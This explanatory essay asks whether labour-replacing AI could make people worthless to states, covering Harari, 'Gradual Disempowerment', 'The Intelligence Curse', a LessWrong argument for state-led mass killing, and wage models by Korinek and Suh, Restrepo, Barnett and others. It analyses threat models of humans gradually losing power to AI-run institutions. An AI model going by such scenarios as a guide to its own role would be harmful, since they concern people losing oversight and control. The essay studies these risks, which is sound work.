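# Could advanced AI make people worthless to states, and would poor countries be hit first?

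## The argument and the disagreement over which countries it covers

Governments support their populations partly for moral, religious and electoral reasons, and partly for a practical one: a state needs workers to run its economy, taxpayers to fund it and soldiers to defend it. Healthy and educated people fill those roles better, so a government recovers part of what it spends on clinics and schools. Since about 2015, a small group of historians, economists and AI researchers has argued that artificial intelligence could take away this practical reason. If machines did the work and the fighting, and the companies that own them paid the taxes, a government could let its people's health and schooling decline without becoming poorer or weaker. Supporting them would still cost money, so in purely financial terms they would look like an expense.

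The argument is about labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people. Several of the writers call much the same thing artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The writers worry about how people would then pay for their upkeep, the resources needed to keep a population alive at a stated standard of living. Today wages cover most of it. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work, rather than for owning capital or land. If that share fell towards zero, and pay fell below the subsistence wage (the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive), most people would depend on property, relatives or the state. The dispute is over whether states would still pay, and which would stop first.

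### How the argument developed

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the argument its best-known form. In a 2015 conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published by Edge, Harari said that twentieth-century medicine had reached the poor because everyone was useful as a factory worker or soldier. He said that armies no longer needed millions of riflemen, that the economy might not need most people by 2050, and that mass medicine could end once people were no longer needed. Kahneman objected that people without work can still kill. Harari replied that medieval peasant revolts had all failed, and that a crowd facing a small, highly technical army would be in the same position.

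In his 2016 book *Homo Deus*, Harari writes that people "will lose their economic and military usefulness", and that the systems around them will then stop valuing them much (quoted in Cruz, 2019, *A frightening world of tomorrow*). Later writers echo this sentence. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reports a talk in which Harari responded to the hope that idle people might simply enjoy their leisure. He said that whoever loses economic power also loses political power.

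The book also argues that twentieth-century elites had a stake in the problems of the poor, but that their successors may find it more efficient to leave the poor behind. In *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, Harari (2017) wrote that the elite in Britain, which has long humanist and welfare traditions, might go on looking after people it did not need. He added that this goodwill might last a few decades, and that in a crisis such as a climate catastrophe the temptation to abandon people would be strong. He placed the "real problem" in India, China, South Africa and Brazil, where a small group with first-rate health care and schooling shares a country with hundreds of millions of poor people.

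In Harari's account, elites want the money to biologically upgrade a few million rich people, whereas later writers have computing power and weapons in mind. Harari gave no estimate of what the poor cost or what abandoning them would save. His forecast in the conversation with Kahneman was also much milder than the train image suggests. He guessed that there would be food for everybody and that the problem would be boredom and a lack of meaning.

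Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument more systematically in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). The title refers to the gradual loss of human influence as institutions stop depending on people. They distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their favour. Explicit control includes voting and choosing what to buy. Implicit control exists because an economy or army that runs on human beings breaks down if it treats them badly enough. They think implicit control may matter more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

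Their chapter on states describes three ties that AI could loosen. The first is tax. A government that taxes workers' earnings gains revenue when workers become more skilled, but it gains much less from their skills if it relies on the profits of AI systems. The second is the state's need for people to staff its police, intelligence services and army. A government has to avoid enraging the part of the population it recruits from, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons weaken both restraints, and they make revolution, the population's last resort, harder to start. The third is law, which people now write, interpret and enforce. If AI systems drafted statutes and decided cases, officials would have less discretion and citizens might no longer understand the rules well enough to use them. Law differs in kind from the other two ties because a state earns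 nothing from citizens who understand its laws. People use the law to press their claims, and this works only to the extent that something makes officials listen.

This could happen without any ruler planning it. Governments would adopt AI because rival states do, and because it costs less than clerks and does not form factions. The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live well, perhaps better than now, but have no say in how society is run. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on a state that no longer needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," one of the co-authors, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation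 80,000 Hours.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, such as oil, land or computing power, beyond the cost of producing it. A rentier state lives mainly on rents and needs little tax from its people. The resource curse is the disputed finding that states rich in natural resources tend to serve their people worse. The intelligence curse is Drago and Laine's claim that income from AI would give states and firms the incentives of a rentier state. They argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people either because people yield a return in taxes or profits, or because people affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. AI that replaces labour would remove the return, while drones and surveillance would reduce the threat. Drago and Laine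 expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, since oil runs out and oil states still need human officials and soldiers.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching state accounts for early signs of the curse, which they say is taking hold when the accounts of rich countries start to resemble those of oil producers. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of state revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. This test is weak because an observer can learn from the make-up of revenue whether a state could do without its workers' taxes, but little about how it treats them. Norway treats its workers very well, and is Drago and Laine's own example of a country that escaped the curse.

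### The argument as a chain of steps

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, takes the reasoning to its extreme. The author thinks most of humanity could die even if there is no artificial superintelligence (ASI), no misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and no leader who wants genocide. The table condenses the post's seven premises and fourteen conclusions.

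| Step | Kind of claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A nation's power comes from military strength and trade, and both need labour and resources | Factual | The part that nuclear weapons and alliances play |
| Up to now, a state that killed its own people lost labour, and so lost power | Factual, about the past | Whether lost labour was the only thing holding states back |
| Most capital and supply chains serve human needs and wants | Factual, about the present | Whether this stays true in an economy run by AI |
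| AI will do most human labour | Forecast | How much work remains for people, and for how long |
| Resources that now go to people can go to arms, industry and exports | Factual, about technology | How well farms, homes and hospitals convert |
| Nations compete, and one with a many-fold advantage can dominate the others | Strategic | Whether the weaker side can deter an attack |
| Eliminating the population becomes the best move for a state seeking power | Strategic | The other costs of killing, and what rulers want |
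| Once one state moves, the rest must follow or fall | Strategic | How much slack rivalry leaves |

The claim about supply chains is sound for at least the United States, where Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. But it describes the economy before AI automates most labour. The post's argument depends on the claim holding afterwards too, because the promised gain is many-fold only if supporting people still takes most of what the economy produces. The argument also moves from the premise that AI will automate most labour to the conclusion that national power will no longer require a human population. A government that still needs a tenth of its people needs their cooperation, which may depend on how it treats their parents and children.

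The step from worthless labour to genocide is the weakest part of the argument. The post counts only one way that genocide harms the state, the loss of labour, and infers that once labour is worthless the state loses nothing. It leaves out armed resistance, soldiers who refuse to take part, wrecked cities and foreign retaliation. The argument also lacks a premise that rulers maximise national power, and many care more about their office, their fortune or their relatives. The post relies instead on rivalry, in which states with gentler aims lose to states without them. This works only if rivalry is so fierce that a country that spends even a modest amount on its people cannot survive.

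This is hard to believe of the great powers because they have nuclear weapons. The author argues that no coalition would stop the first mover, since attacking a nuclear state based on a forecast is too dangerous. But the same danger protects a nuclear state that keeps feeding its citizens. A commenter made a similar point, that drones improve on rifles but do not replace a nuclear deterrent. The author replied that the first nations to reach this stage would all have nuclear weapons. If so, none of them could easily overrun another, and the race would put much less pressure on them. Few poor countries have nuclear weapons, so most lack this protection.

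The same commenter thought that inertia alone would probably keep governments from killing their own citizens, but agreed that human welfare would compete for money with autonomous weapons and supercomputers. The author replied with a scenario a little different from the genocide in the original post. Land, food and water would go to exports and other uses, people would lose their homes and starve, and active killing might follow if they resisted.

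Drago and Laine rely on a more careful version of the rivalry step, taken from a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues. *Anarchy as Architect* argues that states cannot freely choose how to organise themselves, because some arrangements lose wars. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small chariot-riding elite. Iron was common enough to arm many men, so power spread more widely. Such technologies narrow the range of societies that can survive, but seldom to just one. AI could rule out some of the kinder arrangements and leave others viable. The last rows of the table depend on how many kinder arrangements would survive, and the LessWrong author assumes that none would.

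### Property and people abroad

People without wages might still live on what they own, but *AGI & War*, another LessWrong post, gives a reason to doubt that this would be safe. It replies to the economist Garett Jones, who had pointed out that powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them. The author agrees that this is true today, and argues that it is because people produce most of the value in a modern economy and are very hard to control by force. An invader would destroy what it wanted to take, so powerful countries trade instead.

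If a country's yearly income is *Y* and labour's share of it is λ, an invader who cannot make the inhabitants work captures at most (1 − λ)*Y*, the income from land, minerals and capital, and must subtract the cost of the war and the trade it gives up. Kulveit and colleagues report that the American labour share has stayed around 60% for over a century. At that share, an invader could capture at most 40% of income, but this limit approaches 100% as λ approaches zero. The post adds that a conqueror could run copies of its own AI on the captured territory, so that production and trade would continue without the former inhabitants. It gives the example of the United States occupying Mexico, which today would be costly and would ruin a valuable trading partner, whereas after AGI Mexico's natural resources would be the valuable part.

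The calculation is too favourable to the invader in some respects. Ore and farmland survive a war, but data centres and power stations may not, and a defender who expects to lose can blow them up. The author also writes as if taking property required killing its owners, which it does not. The post does establish that property is a poor substitute for labour as a source of security. Workers can refuse to work, but the owner of a mine has no comparable way to withhold it from an army occupying it. Shares and pensions at home are insecure too, because they are worth something only as long as courts and police honour them.

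### Losing leverage, neglect and killing

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish between three outcomes that need different evidence. People lose bargaining power when they can no longer hurt a government by withdrawing their work or cooperation. They suffer neglect when the government stops paying for their schools, clinics and pensions. The third outcome, mass killing, is the deliberate killing of large numbers of defenceless people outside combat.

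People could lose their bargaining power even if everyone still had a job. borretti.me's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers the jobs that might survive automation because customers want a human being to do them. If all the personal chefs and fitness instructors went on strike, the state would carry on as before. On this view, a group has power if it can coordinate and has either the means of violence or work that the state cannot do without. In France, services make up about 80% of the economy, but strikes in the rest can paralyse the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. The author dislikes this part of the theory because it is hard to refute, since a country might stay democratic until machines took over the docks.

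A state neglects people only when they have lost their leverage over it and those who govern have too little other motive to pay for them. How deadly neglect is depends on what people have left. A farming family with its own land can survive a government that ignores it, while a family in a city flat with no wage cannot survive for long. Neglect kills on a large scale when somebody also takes the land and water. The Doom argument's author describes something close to this in the replies.

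Showing that people have become useless to a ruler does not show that the ruler would kill them, since ignoring them is easier and safer. To have a reason to kill them, the ruler must also want something they have or see them as a threat.

The pressure can also come from inside or outside a country. Domestic pressure is a government's incentive to spend less on its own people. Outside pressure is the incentive of strong states to stop trading with, aiding or sparing people in other countries. Harari's example of a Brazilian elite that abandons its own poor is about domestic pressure. His remark to Kahneman that cheap labour in Africa or South Asia would count for nothing, and that countries left behind would get no second chance, is about outside pressure. *AGI & War* also deals with outside pressure. Drago and Laine describe a less overt form, in which governments would find it hard to extend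 a basic income to non-citizens and would lose their main economic reason for letting immigrants in. They say the result could look like "a global caste system based on country of birth".

Rivalry between states mixes domestic and outside pressure. When a government squeezes its own citizens to keep up with a foreign competitor, the pressure is domestic but its cause is foreign. When a poor country loses buyers for its exports, the pressure comes first from outside, and its rulers then decide who bears the loss. But a country can be exposed to one kind of pressure and hardly at all to the other. A government with valuable minerals and almost no army might treat its people well and still lose their land to a foreign power.

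### Which states would feel it

Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to reach every state, which is also the conclusion of the Doom argument. On this view, institutions that resist the pressure lose to those that give way, and wealth doesn't protect a country, because rich countries compete too. This is persuasive about influence but less so about survival, since nuclear powers can tolerate some inefficiency, and relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues define it, is compatible with everyone being comfortable. Even if the pressure eventually reaches every state, decades could separate the first from the last.

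Harari argues that the burden falls mainly on poor states. A poor government has less to spend and more people who need help, and any welfare tradition it has may be weak. Countries that neither own the machines nor have a deterrent must also rely on the goodwill of those that do. Still, Harari's list of countries is odd. India's poor vote in very large numbers. China builds its own advanced AI, and Drago and Laine count the Chinese firm DeepSeek among the companies that aim at AGI. And a poor country where many people grow their own food may lose less when wages disappear than a rich one where almost nobody does.

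Another view is that what matters is a country's institutions, and that income is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to them. Political scientists call the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power a winning coalition. A ruler who needs only a few generals and relatives can pay them from rents and do without everyone else, while one who needs half the electorate has to provide for many people. On this view, a poor democracy could do better than a rich autocracy. Drago and Laine come close to this position when they discuss remedies. They point to Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, and conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. Kulveit and colleagues identify a weakness in relying on democratic institutions, which is that elections work partly because officials, police and soldiers are people who would object if someone cancelled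 them.

It is possible that no state would abandon its people, because governments have other reasons to support them. Drago and Laine themselves list two besides incentives: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, and affluence, which makes help affordable. They expect AI to increase affluence greatly and to affect morals in ways that are hard to predict. borretti.me ranks institutional inertia as the most likely reason disempowerment might not happen, and gives the example of older voters, who have no jobs but are the most powerful group in every Western country. Pensioners do suggest that a group can keep its claim on the state after it stops working, although they live among working relatives who expect to be old one day. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI may bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, and treats the collapse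 of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study.

Drago and Laine reply to the optimists that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point, and that people should distrust any arrangement in which they have no power. This is a fair warning about the long run, but it has less force if the economy grows so much that feeding and housing everyone costs next to nothing, because a government would then gain very little if it stopped providing for people.

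## Economic models of wages when machines can do all work

How much people would rely on a government's goodwill depends partly on their wages. Writers who say that AI will make labour worthless may mean that labour's share of income will fall towards zero, that wages will fall, or that wages will fall below subsistence. These are separate claims, since labour's share can collapse while every worker gets richer.

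The table uses invented figures to show three possible futures for an economy of 100 workers that now produces $10 million a year and pays out 60% of it in wages.

| | Yearly output | Labour share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10 million | 60% | $60,000 |
| Wages rise | $200 million | 6% | $120,000 |
| Wages fall | $50 million | 6% | $30,000 |
| Wages fall below subsistence | $50 million | 0.1% | $500 |

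The labour share drops by at least nine tenths in all three futures. Yet wages double in one of them, because output grows twentyfold.

The examples in this section also assume that bare survival for one adult without children costs $700 a year in a poor country and $9,000 in a rich one, where rent and food cost more. A typical worker is assumed to earn $1,400 a year in the poor country and $60,000 in the rich one. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Halving everyone's wages would leave the rich-country worker well above the survival level and the poor-country worker exactly at it.

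Higher wages would not protect workers' leverage as taxpayers. A government that taxes all income at one rate gets 60% of its revenue from wages today, but would get 6% in the scenario where wages double.

### Automation against investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) treat work as many very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures ranks low, while walking over uneven ground ranks high, although people find it easy. As computing improves, a threshold moves up the ranking, and machines can do every task below it. Production requires all the tasks, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

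Suppose machines can do a fraction Φ of the tasks, and the economy has *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour would. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Automation raises the ratio of tasks machines can do to tasks only people can do. Once that ratio exceeds the amount of capital per unit of labour, there are more people than the human-only tasks can usefully employ. Some of them return to tasks that machines also do, where they compete with machines directly, so the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

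Wages therefore rise before they fall. Early automation puts plentiful capital to work and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, while late automation crowds workers into a few tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. This pattern is compatible with two centuries in which machines raised pay. In his talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so because people were the bottleneck.

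Investment pushes wages up, since every new machine makes labour scarcer relative to capital. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks faster than that, wages collapse to the return on capital. If it shrinks more slowly, wages rise forever, and they rise fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year.

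Their four simulated runs differ in how hard the hardest tasks are. In the run closest to past experience, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero, and output and wages both grow by about 2%. Two other runs assume that human work has a maximum difficulty, which machines reach after 20 years in one run and 5 in the other. Wages collapse before full automation in both, after only about three years in the faster one. In the last run, a burst of automation leaves some tasks that machines still can't do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse there too, but they recover from around year 9, when investors have added enough capital to make human labour scarce again. Wages would not recover without those remaining tasks, because adding machines cannot make labour scarce if machines can do everything.

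When wages collapse in these runs, the published values imply a fall from about 1.40 units to 0.50, a loss of 64%. The same percentage loss would cut a $60,000 wage to about $21,000 and a $1,400 wage to about $500, which is too little to survive on. After the collapse, the wage stays flat while the economy grows by 18% a year, so labour's share of income approaches zero. However, the model does not tie the 0.50 to the price of food, and Korinek and Suh do not claim to have found a subsistence crisis.

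A later model, presented in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), suggests that labour income can survive even as the tasks that only humans can do dwindle towards nothing, provided that technology makes people productive enough in the remaining tasks or capital grows fast enough. As a rough illustration, if the amount of human work fell to a hundredth of its former level but each unit became two hundred times as valuable, labour income would double.

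### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue without more of it, as with producing energy, feeding people and delivering goods. Other work, which may include crafts, hospitality and customer support, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed number of people cannot keep up with an economy that grows without limit. Restrepo lists policing and national security as likely bottlenecks, so on his account states would eventually stop needing human police and soldiers too.

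When machines can do all work, a worker is worth the computing power they save. If matching one person's output takes *c* units of computing power a year at a price of *p* per unit, no employer will pay that person more than *p* × *c*. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than this limit for their own work, because otherwise employers would save money by replacing them.

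*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has a similar ceiling on wages. While firms are adopting AI, the workers it can replace earn exactly the price of the AI that does their work. Once AI is cheaper, all these workers move into building AI. That move assumes building AI still takes people, which would be doubtful if AI could replace labour.

Suppose that the computing power, robots and electricity needed to replace one worker cost $10,000 a year. An employer who cares only about output will then pay a worker at most $10,000. In the rich country, this is a sixth of the old wage and $1,000 more than a single adult needs to survive. In the poor country, wages don't change, because an employer wouldn't spend $10,000 to replace a worker who costs $1,400. Even if the machine did the work of five such workers, the employer would be willing to pay each of them up to $2,000, which is still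 more than they earn.

If the cost of replacing a worker with a machine then falls to $500, employers in both countries will pay a worker at most $500. That wage is $200 less than the poor-country worker needs to survive and $8,500 less than the rich-country worker needs.

This reverses the order in which countries' wages fall below subsistence. When all wages fall by the same percentage, workers in poor countries drop below subsistence first. When all workers face the same machine price, rich-country workers drop below it first, as soon as the machine costs less than $9,000, while poor-country workers are safe until it costs less than $700. Rich-country workers have more savings to fall back on, and some of their living costs, such as rent, might fall along with local wages. But poor-country workers' only protection in this example is their low pay.

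The example also keeps the price of food constant, and Restrepo's most hopeful result comes from letting prices change. He shows that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group cannot earn less in real terms than they did before AI. Suppose 1% of the workforce, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a region without AI and worked as people used to. They would produce 1% of the old economy's output. The AI economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If those wages were below the old level, the move would increase total output, so in a competitive market it would already have happened. A machine could therefore replace an average worker for $500 only if goods had become so cheap that $500 bought at least as much as the old wage.

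The proof no longer holds if people also need land, energy or minerals, because the region without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but replies that AI would help expand supplies of land and energy, and that total income from wages and land would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But while nearly everyone owns their labour, many people own no land and would gain nothing from higher rents.

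Restrepo's result about the labour share needs much weaker assumptions. Computing power can grow without limit but pay can't, so the share falls towards zero whether or not workers are well paid. He estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and cites an estimate that all computers together might one day reach 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains come to about 10²⁸, so machines would have 10²⁶ times as much computing power. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in the AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that workers will lose their leverage, and in Restrepo's model this happens even as pay rises.

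These results describe a limit that the economy approaches over unlimited time. In a discussion of the model on the site Empiricrafting, the economist Andrey Fradkin doubted that they are very informative about the next hundred years. His co-host Seth Benzell thought the labour share would probably fall a lot, and gave a 71% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are now.

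### Fixed land and the missing wage floor

The most direct case for wages below subsistence is Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett. It begins with a standard equation for output,

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ,

in which *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *A* is productivity, and the exponents give the strength of each input's effect. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *aA* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ. Because *a* is less than 1, more labour means a lower wage unless capital or productivity grows as well. AI that can fully substitute for people counts as more labour.

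In the short run, the danger is that AI multiplies faster than everything it works with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labour with no new capital cuts the wage by 84%, and a hundredfold increase in capital restores it. Investors' incentives offer some protection. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI that substitutes perfectly for workers lowers its own rental price along with their wages, which should encourage investors to build railways and factories instead. Barnett thinks the simple version could be misleading, since AI would also speed up construction and research, and that wages could plausibly keep rising for many years after AGI.

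Land is different because investment cannot produce more of it. If land has an exponent of 0.1, *b* is lowered to 0.3, and labour and capital expand a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold and the wage halves. Doubling productivity would cancel the loss, so land holds wages down only slightly when production depends on it this little. If the exponent for land is 0.3, the same expansion cuts the wage by 87%.

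The long-run case therefore depends on productivity growth ending. Barnett argues that it must, because even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument that growth has a limit, but it gives very little indication of when growth would reach it, and a limit thousands of years away would not affect any policy today.

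Korinek and Suh find that a fixed input such as minerals could hold down wages much sooner. When they give that input a weight of 10% and hold productivity constant, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labour is permanently no longer scarce, even though some tasks always remain for people. When they instead let machines automate research, productivity grows rapidly and wages rise with it. They don't model the two effects together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

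Barnett's other argument is that machines remove the floor under wages. In farming societies, population growth pushed wages down to subsistence, but they could not stay below it, because people starved and the survivors' labour became scarcer. Owners of machines will keep adding them as long as each one earns enough to cover its electricity and hardware. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and a machine that did a person's work on the same power would use 876 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $88 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with hardware included, the total could be far less than a person needs for food and shelter.

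Barnett estimates the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal judgements that do not follow from the equation. He also says that people might live comfortably on investments, welfare and charity. In *Life after work*, written for Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off while wages collapse. Their forecast depends on who receives the income from the machines.

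Cheaper goods can make land harder to afford. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated goods get cheaper while the supply of something else, such as land or grid connections, stays fixed. Buyers who spend less on automated goods may use the savings to bid for the fixed asset, and its owners collect the higher rent. A family that owns its home and fields gains from both changes, while tenants may pay more for housing even though almost everything else has become cheap.

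### Comparative advantage and the horse

Many economists expect people to keep earning because of comparative advantage, the principle that producers gain by concentrating on goods for which they give up the least other output, even if someone else is better at making everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the optimists, gives a worked example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours for the same amount of food, so Sylvania gains from trade even though it is slower at making both goods.

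The economist Noah Smith applies this to AI on his blog Noahpinion, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published in 2024 and reissued in 2026 with clarifications. In his example, a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but it produces $1,000 less as a doctor than as an engineer, so the human sees the patient.

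Smith adds that more computing power does not undo this. A richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so using it on ordinary jobs means giving up more, and rich customers can pay more for human work. If the average income were $10 million, people might readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

Recent prices give this some support. In a 2026 interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more than three years earlier, even though the world had far more computing power. But Trammell noted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip performance, can also mean that the value of a computation halves every 18 months. For decades, people added computing power faster than they found valuable uses for it.

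The doctor example depends on the amount of computing power being fixed. If a clinic can rent more for $150 an hour, it runs an AI doctor without taking any from the engineers. A human doctor whose hour is worth a fifth as much can then charge no more than $30. This is Restrepo's ceiling again, and he explains that trade theory does not remove it because comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialise completely. A large enough producer makes both goods and sets their relative price, which the small producer has to accept. The 2026 forum post *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that the principle implies some human work will keep some value, but does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

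Horses show how bad the terms of trade can get. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived. Smith explains that their feed got cheaper, but city land for stables and the human time needed to look after them became too valuable, so owners sent them to the glue factory. In the hot dogs and buns example, both countries are assumed to go on existing, whereas a horse exists only if someone finds it worth keeping.

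People need land and energy, as machines do. Suppose a worker earns $500 a year and rents a plot that grows $700 worth of food. If a solar farm offers the landlord $5,000 for the plot, the worker cannot match it, even though other people would still gain by buying the worker's labour. If the worker owned the plot, they could sell it and live on the $5,000 for seven years, as long as the courts enforced their title. Yudkowsky notes that European colonists could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but that the land could be worth more to the colonists than its owners' labour. Comparative advantage does not protect people from this kind of outside pressure.

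Smith accepts much of this. In the 2026 version he says the economic danger of AI is that it could take the land and energy people need, and he supports some limit on data centres. He mentions farms that use most of the Colorado River's water while nearby households go short, and cash crops that probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He thinks energy may never become the main constraint, because chip factories are so hard to build that their cost doubles every four years. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve.

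That last expectation is reasonable for countries where voters or officials can insist on it. But it depends on the government wanting to protect people who bring in no revenue, which Harari and later writers doubt. A limit on data centres in one country does little for people elsewhere if foreign buyers bid up the price of their food.

### Paying for a human being

The comparison with horses overlooks the fact that horses did not buy services from each other. Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that people will pay for human involvement itself, and will spend more of their money on it as machines make other things cheap. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, chefs and performers.

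The move out of farming is a good historical precedent. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. As farming became more productive, food took up less of people's budgets, and workers moved into manufacturing and then services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, because richer people want different things, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. The relational categories already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

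In an experiment with Kristóf Madarász, Imas also found that people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but an AI-made print by 21%. The experiments show that people value a human origin in art, where it has always mattered. They are weaker evidence about nursing or teaching, where a patient or parent may care most about results. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks the human touch.

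Trammell has a more basic objection, which he makes in a comment on the essay and in the interview with Patel. He argues that what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to future spending, because AI will produce goods that do not exist yet. He asks what an economist in medieval Mongolia would have predicted about automation. Someone who knew only horses, yurts, yoghurt and singers might have expected people to get their fill of the first three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars, phones and thousands of other goods, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell's central prediction is that new machine-made goods will keep absorbing the extra income, though he says it could go either way.

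Patel also objected that people who provide services for each other still need to buy machine-made goods, so money keeps leaving the human economy, while robots building factories have no use for human services such as a barista's. Trammell added that the rich people who always want more capital will save the most and end up with most of the wealth, so their spending would determine the labour share.

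Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that labour will remain a substantial part of a rich economy. His argument is stronger on whether workers could earn enough to live on than on the labour share, because even a tiny part of a vast income could support many teachers and nurses. But those workers would need customers with money, and Imas says the picture is potentially more worrying for developing countries, which have grown by making commodities for rich ones. A nurse in Lagos cannot easily sell care to someone in Chicago, and if Nigeria's exporters lost their buyers, fewer people in Lagos could afford to pay her.

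### Assumptions about robots, land and ownership

Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer puts into the model.

| Source | Machines | Land and energy | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Do any automated task as well as people; do all tasks in some runs | Absent at first, then added as a fixed input | One household owns everything |
| Restrepo | Do all work, including physical work, given enough computing power | Absent from the main wage result | Income from machines goes to owners of computing power |
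| Barnett | Replace people fully, including in physical work | Fixed and essential | Left out, since the essay is about wages |
| *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* | Make some goods cheap | In fixed supply | Each person holds a stated amount of the fixed asset |
| Noahpinion | Better than people at everything, but limited by chips | The main danger if energy becomes the limit | People own the AI and receive its profits |
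| Imas | Make commodities, but cannot supply human involvement | May absorb much of the income | Enough people can afford human services |

The entry for Korinek and Suh in the last column is for a single household that loses most of its wage but owns all the machines, so its total income soars. In a real country, some families would own many machines and others none, so the same equations would imply a boom for the first group and destitution for the second.

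The cost of replacing a cleaner or farm worker includes a robot as well as software. Restrepo accounts for this by counting energy and computing power as a single bundle. If capable robots stay expensive for decades after cheap software has taken over office work, manual workers will keep a higher wage ceiling, which would help countries where most people do manual work.

Economists cannot predict wages from theory alone because key measurements are missing. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages either grow forever or collapse depending on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty, and nobody knows whether they do. Imas told Patel that economists lack even basic data on how much consumers would pay to keep a person involved in particular services.

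The models also assume that property rights are respected and that peace holds. "We don't have any political economy in any of our models," Imas said of his own work and Trammell's. A wage forecast cannot show whether a government would tax the owners of machines, whether it would spend the money on people without wages, or whether a stronger state would respect a weaker one's right to its land.

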